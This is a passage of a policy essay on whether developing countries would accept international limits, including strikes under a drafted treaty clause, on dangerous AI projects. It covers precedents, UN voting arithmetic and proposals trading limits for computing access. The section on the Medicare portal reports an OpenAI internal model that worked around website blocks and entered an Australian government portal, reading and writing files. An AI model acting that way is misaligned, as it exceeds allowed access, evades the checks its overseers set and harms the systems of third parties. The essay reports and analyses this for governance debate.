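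Most of the new participants, though, have only signed a text with no obligations or joined an organisation that does not yet operate. Cai and Guan (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that getting developing countries onto a list of signatories is easy, and that real inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models, regulate what they buy and obtain computing power. They cite a count of about 260 data centres in all of Africa, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States.

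Cai and Guan do not expect the Global South to act as one on AI, and they sort its members into four types. Most African states put development first, and South-East Asian states balance competing rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates want their own technology and regulations, while small island states largely adopt what international bodies offer them. The third group, which cares most about autonomy, includes the governments most likely to host a project that others might want to stop.

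### The case for pressing for limits

Some people from developing countries argue that their governments are asking for the wrong things. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), the Kenyan researcher Cecil Abungu and his co-authors urge these governments to treat the most advanced systems as their own concern and to take part in governing them. A disaster caused by such a system would also reach poorer countries, which have weaker hospitals and cyber defences and no share in the profits or the decisions. They would lose almost nothing today from a strict limit on the most capable systems, because they are not building any.

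The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that nobody may build, with robust enforcement. Its suggested examples include systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, and systems that people could not shut down after losing control of them. The Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

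That deadline will pass without an agreement. Magliveras observed in August that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Ressa and Santos signed as individuals, and neither the Group of 77 in Geneva nor the 90 governments in New Delhi took up the idea. The call shows that respected people in developing countries want binding limits, but not that their governments do.

Small countries have pressed for strict limits on a global danger before. Island states, which emit very little carbon, campaigned for years to get the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees into the 2015 Paris climate agreement. But the sea was already rising, and scientists agreed on the cause. A finance minister weighing warnings about superintelligence against the jobs a data centre would bring has much less evidence to go on.

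### The suspicion of a pretext

Others see warnings of catastrophe as a new reason to keep latecomers out, and they have a recent example. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule, justified on national security grounds, that let 18 close allies buy advanced American chips freely and capped sales to most other countries. It also restricted exports of the most powerful closed models, identifying them by the amount of computation used in training, as the proposed AI treaties do. India, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, was among the capped countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, and Kratsios reminded his audience in Delhi that the rule had put India in a "second tier".

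In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker, who works on digital policy in Geneva, describes how people with power present one disputable forecast about AI as settled, then treat ordinary rules as a luxury and hard bargains as the only responsible course. He was writing mainly about forecasts of economic decline, but an emergency clause that allows strikes on AI projects rests on the same kind of reasoning. In his account, poorer states must then choose between the UN, China's new organisation and Pax Silica, which makes access to chips depend on political alignment. He also criticises a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for an American standards body, financed by the AI companies, to vet advanced models before they reach the American market.

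Campaigners use stronger language. *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), from the Forum and the Global South Alliance, blames AI for consolidating "the neocolonial structures of development" and points out that American and Chinese companies control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. The two networks want the UN to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", the climate diplomacy principle that all countries share a duty but rich ones do more. For AI that could mean strict rules for the leading companies and looser rules for everyone else. Those looser rules would be unacceptable to anyone who thinks a single superintelligence built anywhere would be fatal.

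Whether the suspicion is fair depends largely on how high the limit is. Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would restrict the Emirates, whose Falcon 180B took more compute than that to train. A limit a hundred times higher would, for now, affect only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese. The chip rule did serve American interests, but a powerful state can exploit a real danger, and developing countries would suffer from that danger either way.

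Public opinion gives these governments little reason to change course. The Pew Research Center reported in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) that only 12 per cent of adults in Kenya and 14 per cent in India had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half in several rich countries. Brazilians were among the most worried, and roughly half were more concerned than excited. A larger survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG the same year found that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39 per cent in advanced ones. Its online panels probably overrepresent educated city dwellers. Both surveys asked about trust and worry in general, so they reveal little about how people would view foreign pressure to close a project in their own country.

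### Limits in exchange for access

Stauffacher, a former Swiss diplomat, proposes a bargain meant to satisfy both camps. All countries would accept a narrow set of binding rules to prevent loss of control of the most advanced AI systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. In return, the countries with the technology would share it. National governments would decide everything else about AI, from content rules to industrial policy.

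The rules would apply only to systems that were trained with more computation than a threshold set between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and that showed abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. By the usual estimate, Falcon 180B used less than a twentieth of the lower figure. The UN's scientific panel would review the threshold regularly. Stauffacher argues that such rules would be neutral because they would depend on what a system can do, not who built it.

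He proposes three forms of access. Countries could adapt existing open models to their own languages, health services and farms, which he thinks would deliver most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. Neighbouring countries could jointly fund regional computing centres, as European states did for particle physics at CERN. Development banks could pay for models that anyone may use, such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities released with its data and training methods. He considers access the decisive half of the deal, because most governments will refuse limits if the leaders seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

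The argument has several strengths. It starts from what the Group of 77 requests, asks developing countries to give up something few of them could do anyway, and follows the structure of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Stauffacher knows that many developing countries feel cheated by that treaty, and insists that access this time must be "real, funded, and early".

It is hard to see who would fund it. The Group of 77 asks only for voluntary financing, the American government rejects global governance, and China has so far offered training places and demonstration centres. Most developing countries also have little to bargain with. A promise not to build superintelligence matters little to Washington or Beijing if it comes from a country that could not build it, and the two could make a deal with each other, as MIRI recommends. A few countries do have leverage. Malaysia is the world's fourth-largest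 net exporter of AI-related hardware, according to an International Monetary Fund ranking that Starr cites, and the Gulf states have money and energy. Lesotho and Togo, which both signed in Shanghai, have much less leverage.

The high threshold would also be hard to keep. If better algorithms cut the computation needed about threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then in three years a training run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the size of Falcon's, would match one of 10²⁶ FLOP today. The scientific panel would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same abilities, and each cut would bring more latecomers under the rules. Raising the capability requirement instead would let dangerous abilities spread. The bargain would therefore become harder to accept as training took less computation.

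Sharing also makes AI harder to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can take them back, and a harmless open model may be a good starting point for building a more dangerous one. Regional computing centres would give inspectors more sites to watch. Stauffacher acknowledges part of this problem when he warns that capable models are moving onto smaller devices, and that a few large sites may not be able to serve as checkpoints for long.

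He models the whole scheme on banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on extra rules for banks whose failure would endanger the world economy and left other banks to national supervisors. The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board wrote those rules, and the only developing countries that belong to them are the larger economies. The rules are also not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own law. So although banking is a good example of governing only the most dangerous institutions, it is a poor example of a binding rule that small countries helped to write.

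Stauffacher does not say what would happen to a country that broke the rules. If access to computing were the reward for compliance, the obvious penalty would be to withdraw it, which would quickly disrupt a country that ran its hospitals and tax office on a shared computing centre. The suppliers could then coerce that country without using force. Given their objections to sanctions imposed outside the Security Council, developing countries would probably want to know, before signing, who could cut off their access.

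## How an AI norm would differ from the precedents

Developing countries have accepted, at least on paper, outside coercion against governments that massacre their own people, and many have voted for sanctions over secret nuclear work. An AI project doesn't closely resemble either case. The table compares the precedents with an AI intervention norm as written in Article XII, the clause on force in the MIRI drafts.

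| | Harm | Victims | Judge of the evidence | Likely targets | What accepting states get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **African Union, Article 4(h)** | Three named crimes | The target's own people | All member governments | Any member | A vote on every case |
| **R2P** | Four named crimes | The target's own people | The Security Council | States without a veto | A closed list of crimes and Council control |
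| **Non-proliferation** | Weapons programmes that inspectors can partly see | Neighbours and rivals | The IAEA, then the Council | States outside the recognised five | Help with civilian nuclear work and a promise of disarmament |
| **Strikes on Iran** | Visible capability, unproven intent | Israel, American forces, the region | The attackers | Iran | Nothing |
| **Article XII** | A catastrophe that has never happened | Everyone | The state that strikes | Any AI project above the limits | Supervised access to computing, for members |

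### Harm that nobody has seen

A government deciding whether to support a strike on AI development would have to rely on theory, laboratory tests and experts who disagree, because no AI system has yet escaped human control and caused a catastrophe. The precedents offered more direct evidence. Massacres usually leave bodies, refugees and witnesses. The cases for intervening in Burundi and Libya rested partly on forecasts, but security forces in both countries had already killed civilians, so other governments were judging how much worse things would get. In Iran, inspectors had measured the uranium.

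Relying on predicted harm makes the norm much harder to accept. Governments dropped "apprehended" loss of life from R2P in 2005, and Malaysia was still objecting to forecasts in 2012. But prediction should also make it easier for leaders to back down, because closing a data centre would only mean admitting to caution. Leaders who let in foreign troops to stop a genocide more or less admit to the genocide.

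Druzin and colleagues, who base a duty to regulate AI on the precautionary principle, concede that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely. African negotiators fought for the same principle in the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which lets a country refuse imports of genetically modified organisms without full proof of harm. But the protocol protects a government's control over what enters its own territory, whereas closing a laboratory in another country on the same grounds would override that country's control over its territory.

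### A danger to everyone

A massacre mostly harms people inside the country where it happens, which is why governments argued for so long about whether it concerned outsiders. A superintelligence that escaped control would harm people everywhere, so the host of a dangerous project could hardly call it an internal affair. This is probably an AI norm's biggest advantage over R2P.

International law has long limited what a state may allow on its own territory. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that crossed the border and damaged farmland in the United States. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm require states to take all appropriate measures against significant harm from hazardous activities on their territory. They cover risks with "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm",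 which closely matches the fear about superintelligence.

Developing countries have used this law themselves. Vanuatu led the campaign for the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change, in which the judges advised that every state owes all other states a duty to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A government that cites the opinion against large polluters would struggle to argue that a dangerous training run is a purely domestic matter.

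The remedies are mild, though. The Trail smelter went on operating under emission limits, and the tribunal counted only serious injury proven by "clear and convincing evidence". When Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river, the court found in 2010 that Uruguay had not properly informed Argentina, but it refused to order the mill's removal. Under the 2001 articles, the host state must assess the risk and consult the states that might be affected, but it decides if they cannot agree. The articles also cover only harm through "physical consequences", so they might not apply to damage that stays inside computers.

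In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. The court ruled that a state may not knowingly let its territory be used to harm others. But it also condemned the Royal Navy for then sweeping the channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. It said a right to intervene in this way would be "reserved for the most powerful States". Other states can therefore demand information about a dangerous AI project and take the host to court, but the danger alone gives them no right to use force.

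The Security Council has more freedom. In September 2014 it adopted a resolution, sponsored by more than 130 states, declaring the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though nobody had intended any harm. This is a useful precedent for treating a possible accident as a threat to the peace. However, the worst-affected governments had asked for help, and the resolution imposed nothing on them.

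### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a foreign government's computer system by itself, though it did little damage. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese explains that researchers at the American company OpenAI were using an internal model to study public spending on medicine. When websites blocked the model, it looked for ways around the blocks. It got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files and wrote files to the server. The government did not believe the model had reached any personal information.

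Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents a minister tabled in parliament. The model, which lacked the usual safeguards of public versions, entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed the public tip address of Services Australia, which runs the portal. Staff took almost 36 hours to notice the message, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived.

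Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set up a taskforce and sought advice on whether to involve the police. He did not claim a right to act on American soil. In his General Assembly speech that week, he promised that Australia would uphold "the sovereignty of all States" if it won a Security Council seat, according to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026). Australia is a close American ally and the harm was minor, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a poorer country would respond to something worse.

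The breach would probably not count as significant harm under the 2001 articles. It also doesn't fit the African Union's position on cyber operations, which concerns unauthorised access by states, because a company's model carried out the breach. But it shows that AI systems can already cause trouble across borders without anyone ordering them to. It also shows how much a harmed country depends on the developer for information. Australia has a 24-hour cyber security centre and still learned of the breach from OpenAI. A ministry in a poorer country might never have found out.

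After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which the Soviet government was slow to admit, governments took only five months to agree to a convention on reporting nuclear accidents. A similar duty to report AI incidents would place little burden on developing countries, since for now it would apply mainly to American and Chinese companies.

### Who would judge the evidence

Under the rules that developing countries accepted, an international body judges the evidence, not the state that wants to strike.

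An impartial judgement is harder to get on AI than on atrocities. Refugees and journalists can report a massacre, and a small country's diplomats can weigh what they say. Judging an AI system takes access to the model, a lot of computing power and specialists, many of whom work for the developer's competitors. A developing country on the Security Council might receive an accusation from the accused company's rivals and be unable to check it.

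Some developing countries do want an outside judge. In September 2026 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Leaders or foreign ministers from Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates signed, but nobody from the United States or China did. The signatories relied partly on past incidents, citing AI systems that had already gained unauthorised access to real computers. They did not say what states should do once convened.

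Guterres made a similar appeal on 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to develop a framework within a year, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He called the spread of AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments.

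### Who the targets would be

R2P and non-proliferation have mostly led to coercion against states without a UN Security Council veto. The most capable AI systems are in the United States and China, so a norm against dangerous AI would instead seem to threaten powerful states most. That should appeal to governments that have complained for decades about double standards.

The norm loses its appeal for governments in the Global South when they ask who would enforce it. Nobody is likely to bomb a laboratory in California or Beijing, and MIRI's revised agreement puts the United States and China in charge of reviewing strikes. The projects that outsiders could attack are in other countries, and there will be more of them as training takes less computation. The norm would apply in principle to the strongest states but would in practice be used against weaker ones, as critics of R2P have always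 predicted.

Most of the targets would also be companies. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) suggests that the most important divide over AI may be between governments and companies, and notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. Targeting companies could make the norm easier to accept, since developing countries accepted resolution 1540's rules on private actors. But each government enforces those rules at home, whereas a strike on a private data centre is still an attack on the country where it stands.

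### What accepting states would get

The main benefit of stopping a dangerous AI project is avoiding a catastrophe, and every country gets that benefit whether or not it accepts the norm. A government therefore has little reason to give up sovereignty for it. The main thing MIRI offers in exchange is supervised access to computing.

Chesterman observes that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about "missed uses". Participants at the Bridgetown summit raised both concerns, according to Xinhua. They urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, and they wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. These proposals, from a summit in a small developing country, are close to Stauffacher's proposed bargain,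 which would exchange limits for access.

The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms", in Xinhua's paraphrase. This position is hard to reconcile with MIRI's plan to keep AI chips in monitored sites under rules that the United States and China can change by themselves.

### Counting the votes

A Security Council resolution to close an AI project, by force if necessary, would need the vote of at least one elected member from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, or Latin America and the Caribbean. Resolutions require nine votes. The five permanent members and the three elected members from Europe and the Western group have only eight, and those other regions hold the remaining seven seats. In most years the ninth vote would have to come from a developing country, though Japan or South Korea sometimes holds an Asian seat.

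The Western votes may be fairly easy to get. The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reports that Australia and Finland are the only candidates for the two Western seats in 2029 and 2030. The leaders of both countries signed the September statement, though they have not endorsed force.

If every other Council member voted in favor, a resolution would need only one vote from the seven elected members from the Global South. Bahrain, another signatory, sits on the Council until the end of 2027 and depends on American protection. If it supplied the ninth vote, the resolution would be lawful but would show very little about acceptance in the Global South. If China and Russia abstained, as they did over Libya, the sponsors would start with six votes and need three of the seven. No resolution can pass if all seven withhold their votes.

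A two-thirds majority in the General Assembly takes 129 votes if all 193 members vote. If 130 of the members are developing countries and all 63 others vote in favor, the sponsors would still need 66 developing countries, slightly more than half. Sixty-five votes against would defeat the proposal. Abstentions make it easier to pass because they do not count as votes. If 43 members abstained, 100 votes would be enough. Many governments that kept quiet about Iran would probably abstain on AI.

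If the laboratory were in the United States or China, that country could veto enforcement action in the Security Council, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement. The General Assembly could still recommend a pause or an inspection, though the country could ignore it. Many developing countries might vote for such a recommendation, as 122 states voted for the nuclear weapons ban treaty in 2017, because it would demand little of them and would apply to a great power.

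Suppose the project is a data centre in a middle-sized state such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. A permanent member might protect the host, especially if one of its companies sold the chips or owns the building. Even without a veto, the sponsors would need votes from states that trade with the host or fear being the next target. The Arab League's request made it much easier for developing countries to vote for force in Libya. Without a similar request from the region, most of the seven would probably abstain or vote against. They would also ask why the owner's home government had not ordered the company to stop.

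Support for intervention would be easiest to win if a private group were developing the AI in a weak state. The host government might invite foreign help, which would make a vote unnecessary. If it had lost control of the area, the Security Council could authorise force, as it has against armed groups in Mali and Congo with support from African members. The Council also unanimously adopted resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. But the case may rarely arise. Reaching MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips roughly a month, at 40% of their top speed. A group could smuggle in that many, but it would be simpler to rent them in a richer country, whose government could object to a strike.

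### Article XII against Brazil's conditions

Brazil's 2011 note on "responsibility while protecting" contains the most detailed list of conditions on the use of force that a developing country has put to the UN since the intervention in Libya. Most of them also apply to interventions for purposes other than stopping atrocities.

| Brazil's condition | Article XII | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention comes first | Other articles cap training and monitor chips | Yes |
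| Exhaust all peaceful means | Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Council come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations" | Partly |
| The Council authorises force, or exceptionally the Assembly | Any party may act alone | No |
| Legal, operational and time limits | Limits on purpose and targets, but no deadline | Partly |
| As little violence as possible, and never more harm than the action prevents | Necessary and proportionate action; care for civilians "wherever practical" | In form only |
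| Action stays within the objectives that the Council sets | The acting state sets and publishes the objectives | No |
| The conditions apply until the authorisation ends | They apply throughout, but the acting state may publish its statement late | Partly |
| Monitoring while the operation is under way | Review by the treaty's council, with no duty to report during the action | No |
| Accountability for those who use force | Possible penalties, which the United States could block in the revised version | Weak |

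Article XII fails on authorisation and monitoring, the two conditions that mattered most after Libya. It is stronger than Brazil's note on how an operation ends, because the strikes must stop as soon as the treaty's agency certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, and no permanent member could prolong them with a veto, as was possible over Libya. Certification is a safeguard if the inspectors are independent of the state doing the bombing and can reach the site.

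The condition on harm hardly restrains anyone who believes AI could cause human extinction. With about 8.2 billion people alive, simple expected-value arithmetic implies that a strike that killed a thousand people would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in eight million. Nobody can measure a change that small, so a government could claim it for almost any strike. Critics of the intervention in Libya could at least argue about how many people Gaddafi's army might have killed in Benghazi.

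### Three milder versions

An AI norm could require Security Council authorisation for every intervention. Most developing countries already accept this rule for the use of force, in the 2005 text on R2P and in the Non-Aligned Movement's statements, so they would have to accept little that is new. However, the United States, China and their friends would be exempt, because both countries can veto Council resolutions.

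The Council may also lose control once it has voted. Stuenkel (2012) recounts in *Dilma's chance to promote RwP in the UN General Assembly* that, after the Libya intervention, Brazil, India and South Africa complained that American, British and French diplomats had arrogantly dismissed their questions about military operations. Evans (2012) says in *Statement by Gareth Evans at the February 2012 UN General Assembly* that Brazil's initiative questioned the Council's working methods, not the merits of R2P. Working methods are easier to repair than principles. If an authorisation against an AI project expired after 90 days, its sponsors would need nine votes to renew it, and the seven members from the developing regions could block renewal by withholding theirs.

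**A treaty that binds only its members** would follow the African Union's example and avoid the worst legal problem in the MIRI drafts, the claim to authorise strikes on non-members. But the countries most likely to join are those with no dangerous projects, and a government that planned one could stay out. Even a member might object when others proposed to intervene, as Burundi did.

Developing countries have also written treaties that protect sensitive sites from attack. In the 1996 Treaty of Pelindaba, which made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, African governments agreed not to attack nuclear installations on the continent. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January, even during crises. Governments that have watched the bombing of inspected sites in Iran may want a similar pledge, which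 Article XII lacks, before they open their data centres to inspectors. Members could make the pledge conditional, so that a state that expelled the inspectors would lose its protection.

**Sanctions without force** almost routinely draw opposition from developing countries when no UN body has approved them, even though they sound like the mildest option. They would also affect countries unevenly. A country that imports all its AI chips can lose its supply overnight, while the United States designs its own and China makes a growing share of what it needs. Security Council sanctions are easier to accept, as the votes on Iran in 2006 and 2025 showed, but like the authorization of force, they need nine votes and can be vetoed.

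Penalties could instead fall on the company. No government needs permission to bar a foreign AI service from its own market or to prosecute a crime against its own systems, as Australia considered doing. Governments in a region could also act together. Chesterman warns that government lawyers are already "hopelessly outgunned" when they take on technology companies, and most developing countries are small markets. A country that shut out an American AI company would also deprive its own users of the service, and the United States might respond with tariffs.
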